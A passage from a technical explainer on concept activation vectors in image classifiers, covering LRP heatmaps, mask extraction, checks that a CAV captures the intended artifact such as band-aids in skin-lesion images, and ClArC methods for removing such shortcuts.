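Flattening a convolutional layer's grid of activations gives the CAV a separate weight for every channel at every position. If the band-aids in the training images are mostly on the left, the weights on the right may stay near zero, so a band-aid there would get little relevance. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that such CAVs need more training images and are more likely to pick up accidental correlations.

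The alternative is to pool each channel over all positions before fitting, which leaves one weight per channel. The choice between adding the values and taking the largest affects the heatmap. Suppose a photograph shows two band-aids, a channel responds to them with 4 and 3 and is zero elsewhere, and its CAV weight is 1:

| Pooling | Score | Relevance at the first band-aid | Relevance at the second |
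|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With sum pooling, the relevance at each position is the activation there times the channel's weight. Average pooling gives the same values divided by a constant. With maximum pooling, LRP normally sends all the relevance to the largest value, so the second band-aid disappears from the heatmap even though the channel responded to it.

Pahde and colleagues use maximum pooling, which suits detection because a small band-aid can score as high as a large one. Multiplying the whole grid by the channel weights would bring the second band-aid back into the heatmap, but the relevances would then add up to 7 instead of the detector's score of 4.

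### The bias term

The classifier predicts that the concept is present when $v^\top a + b$ is positive. LRP-0 assigns the same starting relevance $a \circ v$ with or without the bias, because it both divides and multiplies by this score, which cancels. The bias's share of the relevance is not passed on to the pixels. If the three-unit example has a bias of −1.4, the full score is −0.4 and the classifier outputs "no band-aid", but the units' relevances still add up to 1.0 and the heatmap is still mostly red.

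A large bias can also hide where the evidence is. Suppose a layer has four positions that contribute 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the bias is −4. The full score is 2, so the classifier detects a band-aid, but all four positions are red. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues divide the bias equally among the $H \times W$ positions of the grid, which gives a shifted attribution map:

$$\phi^*_{hw} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_c v_{chw}\, a_{chw}$$

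In the example, every position receives −1, so the map becomes 2, 0, 0 and 0. It now adds up to the full score and marks a single position. The shift moves the boundary between red and blue but keeps the ranking of the positions. Because the bias acts as a threshold, a position is now red only if it contributes more than an equal share of the total needed for a detection.

Dividing the bias equally among positions is a convention, since no position caused it. Another option is to subtract each unit's average activation before multiplying by the CAV. This compares the image with a typical one, but computing the averages requires a set of background images.

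Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues enlarge their maps to the size of the image, smooth them and show only the positive values, rather than running LRP from them. This is quick, but the result is no sharper than the layer's grid, which is 7 by 7 in the late layers of ResNet-50. Combining the shift with LRP would require dividing each position's share of the bias among its channels, which adds another arbitrary choice. It is simpler to start LRP from $a \circ v$ and report the full score, including the bias, next to the heatmap.

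### From heatmap to mask

Many mitigations and tests need a mask that outlines the artifact in each image. Drawing thousands of masks by hand is slow, but a CAV-predictor heatmap can supply a first version. Pahde and colleagues either use the heatmap directly as a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1, or convert it to a binary mask with Otsu's method.

Otsu's method tries every possible threshold $T$ and picks the one that best separates the pixels into a low group and a high group. It maximises

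$$\omega_0(T)\,\omega_1(T)\,\big(\mu_0(T) - \mu_1(T)\big)^2$$

where $\omega_0$ and $\omega_1$ are the shares of pixels in the two groups and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their average relevances. For six pixels with relevances of 0, 0, 1, 1, 7 and 9, a threshold between 0 and 1 scores 4.5, one between 1 and 7 scores 12.5, and one between 7 and 9 scores 7.2. The mask therefore contains the last two pixels.

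Negative relevances should be set to zero first, because the method forms only two groups and might otherwise separate a strongly negative (blue) region from everything else. The method also produces a mask for almost any image, even if the concept is absent, so masks are worth computing only for images in which the artifact has been confirmed by inspection or by a high concept score.

Bareeva and colleagues used a fixed threshold instead. They computed CAV-predictor heatmaps for band-aids, skin markers and light reflections with VGG-16, sorted out by hand those with high relevance in unrelated places, and kept every pixel above 0.3. They also used the heatmaps as soft masks to paste artifacts into clean photographs. If $m$ is the soft mask, the new image is

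$$x_{\text{new}} = m \circ x_{\text{artifact}} + (1 - m) \circ x_{\text{clean}}$$

This produces pairs of images that differ only in what the mask transferred. Any mistake in the CAV carries over into the masks, the pasted images and every measurement based on them.

### Classifier CAVs and pattern-CAVs

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that the weights of a good classifier often point away from the concept they detect. A linear classifier predicts the label from the activations. In the version known as ridge regression, it solves

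$$\min_{v,\,b}\; \lVert t - A v - b \rVert + \lambda \lVert v \rVert$$

where each row of $A$ holds the activations of one image and $t$ holds the labels. Their alternative, the pattern-CAV, reverses the task and predicts the activations from the label:

$$\min_{h,\,b}\; \lVert A - t\,h^\top - b \rVert$$

With labels of 0 and 1, the solution is simply the average activation with the concept minus the average without it:

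$$h = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(A, t)}{\sigma_t^2} = \bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}$$

The pattern-CAV and the classifier's weights differ because of distractors, which are variations in the activations unrelated to the concept. Suppose bright lighting raises two units by the same amount, and a band-aid raises only the first unit, by 1. If lighting is equally strong on average in both sets of images, the pattern-CAV is (1, 0), the change a band-aid makes to the activations. The best classifier has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second unit from the first removes the effect of lighting. The table leaves both vectors unscaled.

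| Image | Activations | Classifier CAV: relevance | Score | Pattern-CAV: relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid, lighting 3 | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | 1 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| No band-aid, lighting 5 | (5, 5) | (5, −5) | 0 | (5, 0) | 5 |

The classifier CAV classifies both images correctly. The pattern-CAV gives the image without a band-aid the higher score, because its score includes the lighting. A classifier CAV may therefore detect a concept better than a pattern-CAV, even though it points in the wrong direction. The negative weight on the second unit only corrects for the first unit's response to light, and doesn't mean that bright light is evidence against a band-aid.

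*Navigating Neural Space* generalises this example. If the distractor moves the units along $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$ and each unit also has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the scores within each group vary least when

$$\frac{v_2}{v_1} = -\frac{\sin\tau\,\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}$$

At 45 degrees without other noise, the ratio is −1, as in the table, and with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$ it is −0.5. The paper proves that logistic regression and SVMs tend to yield such tilted directions rather than the true one. In experiments on VGG-16 with three datasets, pattern-CAVs were closer to the true concept direction in all 13 convolutional layers, while classifier CAVs generally separated the images better.

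Differences in scale also tilt classifier CAVs away from the concept direction. If one unit's activations become 1,000 times larger, the concept direction grows by the same factor along that unit, but the logistic regression weight shrinks by that factor. The tilt doesn't harm the heatmap, because relevance is activation times weight and the factors cancel. The pattern-CAV keeps the right direction but can still give a worse heatmap, because the unit's relevance grows a millionfold and may outweigh that of the other units.

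### How far apart the two directions are

Bareeva and colleagues measured alignment by adding an artifact to an image, recording how the activations changed, and computing the cosine similarity between this change and each CAV. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. For a green box in pictures of synthetic birds, with ResNet-18, the pattern-CAV had a similarity of 0.824 and the classifier CAV 0.101.

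Those two CAVs came from pairs of images with and without the box, which favours the pattern-CAV. For such pairs, the difference between the averages equals the average of the changes, so the test compares the pattern-CAV with the changes that define it. CAVs fitted on ordinary dataset images give a fairer comparison, and their figures were 0.563 and 0.042.

The results for real band-aids in ISIC 2019 are less clear:

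| Network | Pasted pairs: pattern | Pasted pairs: classifier | Ordinary images: pattern | Ordinary images: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.588 | 0.132 | 0.482 | 0.235 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.406 | 0.215 | 0.166 | 0.156 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.454 | 0.054 | −0.077 | 0.080 |

With the ordinary images most users have, the pattern-CAV is clearly better only in VGG-16. In EfficientNet-B0, neither CAV points towards the band-aid, and the classifier CAV scored higher for reflections and skin markers. The pasted band-aids are imperfect because they come from the soft masks described above.

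Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the two kinds of CAV surprisingly similar for everyday objects in ResNet-50, and their visualisations usually looked the same. The small training sets may be part of the reason. With 100 images and 100,000 values per image, nearly every image can help determine the SVM-like boundary, which brings the weights close to a difference of averages.

### Why the heatmap must use the mitigation's own CAV

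Some mitigations remove a CAV's direction from the activations, so that direction needs to match the artifact's effect on them. If the cosine similarity between the direction and the effect is $c$, a fraction $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ of the effect remains after the removal. This fraction is 57% at $c = 0.824$ and 99.5% at $c = 0.101$.

In the lighting example, the classifier CAV would produce an excellent heatmap. The first unit's relevance of 4 consists of 1 from the band-aid and 3 from the lit skin, and the second unit's −3 also falls on the lit skin. If LRP traces these shares exactly, the skin ends up at 0 and the band-aid at 1. But removing the direction (1, −1) would not change how a class score that adds the two units responds to a band-aid. The band-aid changes the activations by (1, 0), and the removal turns this change into (0.5, 0.5), which has the same sum.

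By contrast, the pattern-CAV's heatmap would put 3 units on the lit skin and only 1 on the band-aid, yet removing the pattern-CAV's direction would completely eliminate the band-aid's effect. A clean heatmap from a classifier CAV therefore doesn't show that a mitigation using a pattern-CAV works, and such a mitigation may work even if the pattern-CAV's own heatmap is untidy.

Bareeva and colleagues made their band-aid masks from SVM-based CAVs in an early convolutional layer of VGG-16, but corrected the networks with pattern-CAVs after the last convolutional layer. They used separate SVMs to decide which images needed correcting, and these detected band-aids with 96% to 100% accuracy on held-out images. Each choice suits its purpose, but the mask heatmaps and the SVMs' accuracy can't show that the correction removed the right direction. A heatmap for checking the correction has to be computed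 from the same pattern-CAV at the same layer.

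## Checking that the CAV-predictor has found the intended concept

Fitting a classifier always produces a CAV, even when the classifier has learned something other than the intended concept. The simplest check of a band-aid detector is to look at its heatmaps for several images and see whether the red falls on the band-aids. The result can differ between layers, and a heatmap can look right even when the detector also relies on another feature.

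### Early and late layers

Anders and colleagues made CAV-predictor heatmaps for six artifacts in ImageNet, using VGG-16 and CAVs from layers 4 and 10, counting the input as layer 0. Three of the artifacts occupy the same pixels in every affected photograph: the outline of a digitally drawn laptop lid, a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes, and rounded corners on some pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl). The other three vary in position and appearance. They are the heads of mannequins wearing stoles, a coloured pattern on ocarinas, and men's upper bodies in photographs of swimming trunks. The table also includes the band-aids in ISIC 2019, for which they used a VGG-16 trained on skin lesions.

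| Artifact | Heatmap from layer 4 | Heatmap from layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop lid | whole outline | only the corners of the outline |
| Border | sharper | less complete |
| Rounded corners | on the corners | on the corners |
| Mannequin head | head and stole | almost only the head |
| Upper body | diffuse | only the upper bodies strongly red |
| Band-aid | diffuse, partly on the mole | precise, with the mole neutral or blue |

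At layer 4, some of the relevance on the band-aids was even negative. The overall pattern probably arises because later layers respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears. This helps with a mannequin head, which appears in many poses, but loses detail about a lid that never moves.

The evidence is three images per artifact, which the researchers judged by eye. Band-aids don't always need a late layer. Pahde and colleagues present band-aid heatmaps from the third convolutional layer of their own VGG-16 as a source of masks, and Bareeva and colleagues also took their band-aid masks from an early layer. The best layer probably depends on the training run and on how the researchers pooled the activations, so a layer number from one paper is only a starting point for another network.

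### Features that come along with the concept

No choice of layer can solve the problem with the rounded corners. All the photographs with rounded corners show the same person in the same blue stole, so a classifier can't learn from them whether to detect the corners or the person in the stole. The CAV-predictor heatmaps looked right at both layers, but removing the layer-10 CAV from the network mainly reduced the relevance of the stole.

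A detector for shirt collars had a similar fault, this time visible in the heatmaps. Anders and colleagues had trained a VGG-16 to classify faces as male or female on Adience, a dataset of everyday photographs in which collars are common among the men and rare among the women. They fitted the CAV on men with and without collars. In men's photographs, the layer-10 heatmaps were red on the collar, but uncovered ears were also slightly red, even when there was no collar. Apparently, visible ears often accompany collars in the training examples.

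The detector found collars less precisely in photographs of women, and in one image it seems to have mistaken the outline of long hair for a collar. Someone who had checked only photographs of men with collars would have missed this. The test set should therefore include images of other classes that contain the concept, if any exist, as well as images without the concept.

Some concepts, such as a colour cast, have no location that a heatmap could mark. For these, it can help to look at the relevance of the red, green and blue channels separately, before the software adds them together. Anders and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits after colouring some of the zeros blue. Turning a white digit blue changes its red and green values, so the relevance should be mostly in those channels. This was the case for the CAV-predictor. A CAV fitted on the input came closer to the expected result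 than one fitted after the first convolutional layer.

### Adding the CAV to the activations

A second test uses class scores instead of heatmaps. Anders and colleagues shift the activations of every test image in the CAV's direction at the chosen layer, then run the rest of the network. If the CAV represents an artifact of a particular class (the target class), the shift should raise that class's score and lower the score of each image's true class. The table shows average scores before and after the shift. The scores for "stole" are logits divided by each image's largest absolute logit, and the others are probabilities.

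| Target class and layer | True class | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| Stole (mannequin head), layer 4 | 0.91 → 0.48 | 0.11 → 0.53 |
| Nevus (band-aid), input | 0.97 → 0.38 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| Nevus (band-aid), layer 4 | 0.97 → 0.30 | 0.51 → 0.94 |
| Nevus (band-aid), layer 10 | 0.97 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.94 |

The nevus probability starts at 0.51 because about half of the images are nevi. At layers 4 and 10, the shift makes the network classify most images as nevi. At the input, both probabilities fall, so the CAV there only disrupts the classification.

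The rise in the target class's probability is more informative than the fall in the true class's. The procedure mixes the original activations and the CAV in equal parts, which weakens all the other evidence in the image, so the true class would probably lose some probability whatever the CAV stood for. Shifting the activations by a random vector of the same length would measure this loss.

When a classifier has only two classes, a rise in one class's probability can be misleading, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. In the face classifier, adding the collar CAV at the input lowered the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.32, which raised "female" from 0.49 to 0.68. Adding it at layer 10 raised "male" to 0.94, as expected for a feature that the network associates with men.

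A successful test shows that the CAV represents something that raises the target class's logit, but it doesn't identify what that is. Network B from the toy example computes its nevus logit as $a_1 + 2a_2$, where $a_1$ responds to band-aids and $a_2$ to a mole's pigment. Adding 3 units in the band-aid direction raises the logit by 3, while adding 3 units in the pigment direction raises it by 6. A supposed band-aid CAV that actually represented pigment would therefore do even better in this test.

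A correct CAV can also fail the test. Network A ignores band-aids and computes the logit as $2a_2$, so adding a perfect band-aid CAV does not change the logit. The test therefore needs to be accompanied by the CAV-predictor heatmap, which shows which feature the CAV represents.

### Comparing heatmaps with known masks

Judging heatmaps by eye is slow and subjective. Pahde and colleagues instead measured how well CAV-predictors locate two artifacts. They had inserted the artifacts into the images themselves, so they knew exactly which pixels each one covered. One was a timestamp in images from inside the digestive tract, and the other was a black circle around skin lesions, like the view through a microscope.

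They used two measures. The first is the share of the heatmap's relevance that falls inside the true mask. For the second, they turned the heatmap into a binary mask $M$ with Otsu's method and compared it with the true mask $G$ using intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M \cup G|}$$

An IoU of 1 means the masks are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. The table also shows how well each CAV detected the artifact, measured by AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a random image with the artifact gets a higher concept score than a random one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

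| Network and layer | Timestamp: AUROC | Share in mask | IoU | Circle: AUROC | Share in mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, convolution 4 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| VGG-16, convolution 7 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| VGG-16, convolution 10 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| VGG-16, convolution 13 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
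| ResNet-50, block 1 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, block 2 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, block 3 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, block 4 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The CAV from the fourth convolution of VGG-16 detects timestamps almost perfectly, yet 82% of the relevance in its heatmaps falls outside the timestamp. The tenth convolution has a similar detection score, but the share of relevance inside the mask is nearly three times as high, so the detection score alone is not enough to choose the layer. Timestamps are easiest to locate in the middle or later layers and the circle in the earliest ones, which fits the pattern Anders and colleagues saw.

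The IoU for the circle is low everywhere because the heatmaps mark only its edge, while the true mask covers the whole area. For example, if the mask covers 1,000 pixels and the heatmap marks only 100 of them, along the edge, the IoU is 0.1 even though all the relevance is inside the mask. The edge may be all that the network needs to recognise the circle. In that case, the low IoU reflects a difference between the network's concept and a person's and doesn't mean that the CAV is wrong, though such a heatmap is still a poor mask for covering up the artifact.

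As with the object boxes that Kohlbrenner and colleagues used, a larger mask contains more relevance by chance. The timestamp is much smaller than the circle, so its score of 0.53 is a clearly better result than the circle's 0.50.

An inserted artifact may also leave digital traces that a real one would not have, and a CAV could learn these traces instead of the artifact. Pahde and colleagues show images without an inserted artifact whose concept scores were in the top 1%. These images contained natural artifacts similar to the inserted ones, which suggests that the CAVs had learned more than the traces of insertion.

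### Accurate detectors of the wrong feature

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues deliberately built faulty concept detectors to test whether their accuracy would reveal the fault. For the concept "horse", they first trained a classifier on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more images without horses until they had collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second classifier, using these 50 false positives as its examples of horses. None of its training images contained a horse. They call the vector of its weights a false-positive CAV.

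They repeated this for all 148 kinds of object in their ResNet-50 experiments and tested both classifiers on the same new images. On average, the ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time, and those trained without images of their object were right 74% of the time. The two CAVs for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. By comparison, the ordinary CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which are often in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

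These numbers show that high accuracy is weak evidence that a CAV stands for its concept. But the ordinary CAVs probably rely on backgrounds less than the numbers suggest. The second classifier learns from images that the first one scored highly, so the two are bound to be somewhat similar. A false positive for "horse" could also be a cow, which shares real features with a horse.

The background clearly contributed to the concept score for "car". Images generated to maximise this score showed plants and stretches of road. When the researchers subtracted the component that the ordinary CAV shared with the false-positive CAV, the plants and road became much less prominent.

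A more direct test replaces the background of each test image with a random one. The table shows the average results for three kinds of CAV, each fitted with a separate weight for every position or with one weight per channel (pooled). The mask-trained CAVs learned from outlines of the objects. The last column shows the share of positive evidence that falls on the object. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed this share from the layer's grid rather than with LRP.

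| CAV | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Share on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Pattern | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Pattern, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Mask-trained | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Mask-trained, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

When the background changes, the classifier and pattern-CAVs lose most of their advantage over guessing, which would be right half the time. Part of the drop may occur because an object pasted into a random scene looks unnatural. But the mask-trained CAVs lose much less, which suggests that the classifier and pattern-CAVs were relying on the background.

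More training images helped the classifier CAVs but not the pattern-CAVs. A pattern-CAV is a difference of averages, so a few images of horses on a beach hardly change it if most of the other horses stand in a meadow.

Band-aids are probably an easier case than these everyday objects, because they look distinctive and the comparison images can come from the same class. But a band-aid detector with 98% accuracy still needs the same checks. For example, moving a band-aid onto a different patch of skin should leave its concept score roughly unchanged.

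### Detectors tied to a position

For "building" and some other concepts, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues noticed that the maps often highlighted an upper corner of the image. They suspect that the detector was using sky as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. But the maps highlighted only the corner, not the rest of the sky. This may be because convolutional networks pad the edges of an image with artificial values, which later layers can use to locate the edge. Pooled CAVs were much less prone to the problem.

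Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, recommend checking CAVs both for dependence on position and for entanglement with other concepts. For a CAV with separate weights for each position, a map of the weights themselves can reveal the first problem. It shows the length of the weight vector at each position of the grid:

$$n_{hw} = \sqrt{\sum_c v_{chw}^2}$$

Much larger values on one side suggest that the detector depends on position. The map requires no test images, but it can't show whether the uneven weights matter in practice, because some channels may rarely be active. Flipping or shifting real images and comparing their concept scores tests whether they do.

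Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues turned the flipping test into a score. If $\Delta z$ is the change in activations when an image is flipped and $v$ is a CAV of length 1, the score is 1 minus the average of $|v^\top \Delta z| / \lVert \Delta z \rVert$. Ordinary classifier CAVs scored 0.989 and pooled ones 0.995, where 1 means flipping has no effect. These scores are less impressive than they look, because in a layer with about 100,000 values, a random direction would be nearly at right angles to almost any change and would score about 0.997. Comparing the change in the concept score with the usual gap in that score between images with and without the concept gives a result that is easier to interpret.

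### Concepts that occur together

Two CAVs are entangled if they point in similar or opposite directions. This often happens when the concepts occur together in the data, or when one tends to exclude the other. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) studied entanglement in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. CAVs for attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", were very similar.

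They also created an entangled pair by adding timestamps and white boxes to the photographs. Half the images with a timestamp also got a box, but only 10% of the others did. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to timestamps and another that responds to boxes, each with a value of 1 when the object is present. The average activations are then (1, 0.5) with a timestamp and (0, 0.1) without, so the pattern-CAV for "timestamp" is (1, 0.4). In an image with both objects, the box receives 0.4 of the 1.4 units of relevance, and in an image with only a box, it receives all of it.

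One can detect entanglement by fitting CAVs for all the concepts that might be involved and computing the cosine similarity between each pair. This only works for concepts that somebody has thought of and labelled. In ResNet-50, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that pattern-CAVs for different everyday objects had an average similarity of 0.21, which pooling raised to 0.36. Pooling can therefore make a detector less dependent on position but harder to separate from other detectors.

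Erogullari and colleagues reduce entanglement by adjusting all the CAVs together. If the rows of $C$ are CAVs of length 1, the product $CC^\top$ contains their cosine similarities. The method adds a penalty for every similarity between different CAVs to the usual loss for pattern-CAVs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Selected pairs can get a larger weight. The network itself doesn't change.

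LRP heatmaps of CelebA photographs, made with a VGG-16, show the effect. Blond hair and neckties rarely appear together in CelebA. Before the adjustment, the heatmap for "blond hair" was red on the hair but blue on the necktie, and the heatmap for "necktie" was blue on the hair. The blue means that each feature counted as evidence against the other concept. After the adjustment, the intended regions were still red and most of the blue had gone. In the experiment with inserted objects, the original timestamp heatmap also marked the box, while the adjusted one concentrated on the timestamp, which received a larger share of the relevance than before.

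The adjustment can make detection worse. In most of the experiments, the average AUROC rose at first, then declined and settled slightly below its starting value, while the CAVs became almost perfectly orthogonal. AUROC improved the most for "pale skin", fell the most for "young" and hardly changed for "black hair". In a test of different penalties on VGG-16, values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 gave orthogonal CAVs without lowering the average AUROC, but much larger values reduced it sharply. Erogullari and colleagues therefore suggest stopping the adjustment once the AUROC falls below a chosen limit, using either the average or the concept whose AUROC has fallen the most.

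AUROC measures detection, though, and as the lighting example showed, a CAV that detects its concept well can still point in a different direction from the change that the concept causes in the activations. Some concepts may also overlap for good reason. If a network has a unit for facial hair, both beards and moustaches should activate it, and forcing their CAVs apart would remove part of what the network represents. If an artifact can be pasted into images, comparing the adjusted CAV with the resulting change in activations would show whether the adjustment brought the CAV closer to the artifact or only moved it further from the other CAVs.

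## Computing a difference heatmap before and after a mitigation

Researchers usually fit a CAV for an artifact to repair the network that learned it, and reading a difference heatmap requires knowing what the repair did. The four mitigations described here all use a CAV and belong to a family called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). All four leave the network unchanged up to the layer where researchers fitted the CAV. Projection and its conditional variant alter that layer's output activations, while augmentation and the gradient penalty retrain the layers above it.

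### Projecting out the CAV

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced, needs no retraining of the network. It gives every image the concept score of an average clean image and leaves all directions at right angles to the CAV alone. If $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the mean activation of images without the artifact, the corrected activations are

$$a' = a - v\,v^\top (a - z)$$

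In the earlier three-unit example, the activations were $a = (2, 1, 3)$, the CAV was $v = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$ and the concept score was 1.0. Suppose clean images have an average score of 0.2. The image's score is 0.8 higher, so the projection subtracts 0.8 times the CAV, or $(0.64, -0.48, 0)$. The corrected activations are $(1.36, 1.48, 3)$, and their score is 0.2. The second unit rises because its CAV weight is negative.

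Anders and colleagues give the formula with two different signs, so it is worth checking an implementation against the example. One version, $(I - vv^\top)a + vv^\top z$, is equivalent to the formula above. The other has a minus sign before the last term and would give the example a score of −0.2.

P-ClArC assumes that every other concept is orthogonal to the CAV, so that all clean images have about the same concept score. Real images often violate this assumption. In the skin-lesion network that Bareeva and colleagues examined, some photographs with pale skin or white patches scored high on the CAV for light reflections, so the projection would also remove some of the network's information about the skin.

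The correction can also add some of the band-aid direction to an image. The earlier image without a band-aid had activations of $(0.5, 2, 3)$ and a score of −0.8. The projection adds the CAV, which changes the activations to $(1.3, 1.4, 3)$ and raises the score to 0.2. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, use this effect to explain why removing a timestamp direction from a ResNet-18 made it better at recognising some classes related to timestamps.

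### Adding the artifact during training

Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC), also from Anders and colleagues, shifts activations towards the artifact instead of away from it. The formula is the same, except that $z$ is the mean activation of images with the artifact. If those images have an average score of 1.5, the clean image with activations $(0.5, 2, 3)$ becomes $(2.34, 0.62, 3)$.

During fine-tuning, the method applies this shift to randomly chosen images of all classes and keeps their labels. Some melanoma images now also have the band-aid direction in their activations, so the direction predicts the class less well, and the layers above the cut learn to rely on it less. Anders and colleagues shifted each image with a probability of 50% when they worked on hidden layers in their ImageNet experiments, and mixed its activations with the CAV in equal parts. They also tried pasting artifacts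 such as watermarks into the training photographs.

A-ClArC lets the network learn to use other evidence, whereas P-ClArC doesn't change any weights. If the mole turns blue in a difference heatmap after A-ClArC, the network may have learned to weight it more heavily. After P-ClArC, the same blue can't come from learning, but it can come from the shift in activations, the way later layers respond to that shift, or the scaling of the heatmaps.

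### Penalising the gradient

Dreyer and colleagues argue that A-ClArC reduces a network's sensitivity to the artifact only indirectly. Their Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) measures the sensitivity and adds it to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \left( \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v \right)^2$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_a f(a)$ contains the rate at which the output changes with each activation, so its dot product with $v$ is the rate of change along the CAV. If a class score is the sum of the three units, the gradient is $(1, 1, 1)$, the dot product is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.04. Training could remove the penalty, for example by changing the weights to $(0.75, 1, 1)$. The layers up to the cut stay frozen because training them could move the artifact's direction away from the CAV.

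With several classes, the logits must be combined into one output to compute the penalty. Dreyer and colleagues got better results by giving each logit a random sign before adding them than by adding them unchanged. In a plain sum, opposite effects can cancel. If a band-aid raises the nevus logit at a rate of 2 and lowers the melanoma logit at the same rate, the sum doesn't change and the penalty is zero. If the two logits get opposite signs, the combined rate is 4 and the penalty is 4² = 16.

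RR-ClArC can also target a single class, in which case only the difference heatmap for that class can show whether the mitigation worked. For example, it can stop a network from using timestamps to recognise a tench (a kind of fish) without penalising their use for "digital clock". The difference heatmap for "tench" should then show less relevance on the timestamp, while the one for "digital clock" may show little change.

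The penalty depends only on the effect of small changes in the activations. For example, if a later layer outputs the smaller of the concept score and 1, a small change at a score of 3 has no effect, so the penalty is zero. But removing the band-aid entirely could bring the score to 0 and lower the layer's output from 1 to 0.

### Correcting only some images

P-ClArC changes almost every image, including those where the feature is legitimate. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a horse classifier that relies on hurdles. The direction for hurdles resembles the one for stripes, so suppressing the hurdle direction could make zebras harder to recognise.

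Their reactive version, R-ClArC, runs the original network, then reruns the layers above the cut with corrected activations if a condition is met. Otherwise, it keeps the original prediction. The condition can be that the network predicted a class associated with the artifact, that a separate linear classifier detected the artifact, or both. Bareeva and colleagues also suggest basing the condition on the artifact's relevance or an expert's judgment.

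Several artifacts may need correcting in the same image. Removing their CAVs one after another doesn't work if the CAVs overlap. For example, take activations of $(3, 3)$, CAVs of $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and clean means of zero. Removing the first CAV gives $(0, 3)$, but removing the second then gives $(-1.44, 1.08)$, which has a component along the first again. Bareeva and colleagues remove them together:

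$$a' = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a - z)$$

The columns of $V$ are the CAVs, and $z$ is the mean activation of images that contain none of the artifacts. This formula also works for CAVs whose length is not 1.

When the condition is not met, the original and corrected models are the same, and the difference heatmap is zero everywhere. There may have been nothing to correct, or the detector may have missed a band-aid. A difference heatmap for R-ClArC therefore needs a note on whether the correction was active.

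### Subtracting one heatmap from the other

The procedure is the same for all four mitigations:

1. Give both models the same image, prepared in the same way, and switch off random elements such as dropout.
2. Choose one class and start LRP from its logit in both models.
3. Use the same composite with the same parameters.
4. Compare the total relevance of each heatmap with the model's logit.
5. Subtract the corrected model's relevance from the original model's, pixel by pixel, before any scaling.
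6. Draw the result with zero as the neutral colour, next to the two class heatmaps on a shared scale.

The second step needs attention when the mitigation changes the prediction, because software that explains the predicted class by default might subtract a melanoma heatmap from a nevus heatmap. The result would mix the effect of the mitigation with the difference between the classes.

If LRP conserves relevance, the difference heatmap adds up to the change in the logit:

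$$\sum_d (R_d - R'_d) \approx f(x) - f'(x)$$

Here $R$ and $f$ belong to the original model, and $R'$ and $f'$ to the corrected one. If the logit rose after the mitigation, the total blue should exceed the total red.

We can also subtract the relevances at the CAV's layer. Below that layer, both models compute the same activations, and every propagation rule passes on fixed fractions of the relevance it receives. LRP can therefore start from the difference at that layer and propagate it down to the pixels in a single pass. This gives the same heatmap as subtracting the two pixel heatmaps, and the difference at the CAV's layer also shows which channels gained or lost relevance.

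### Passing relevance through the projection

P-ClArC inserts a projection step into the network, and LRP needs a rule for it. Suppose again that the class score is the sum of the three units, so it falls from 6 to 5.84. The table shows the relevance below the projection for three ways of handling this step.

| Model and treatment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
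| Corrected, relevance passed unchanged | 1.36 | 1.48 | 3 | 5.84 |
| Corrected, LRP-0 | 1.68 | 1.12 | 3 | 5.80 |
| Corrected, ordinary gradient | 1.20 | 1.60 | 3 | 5.80 |

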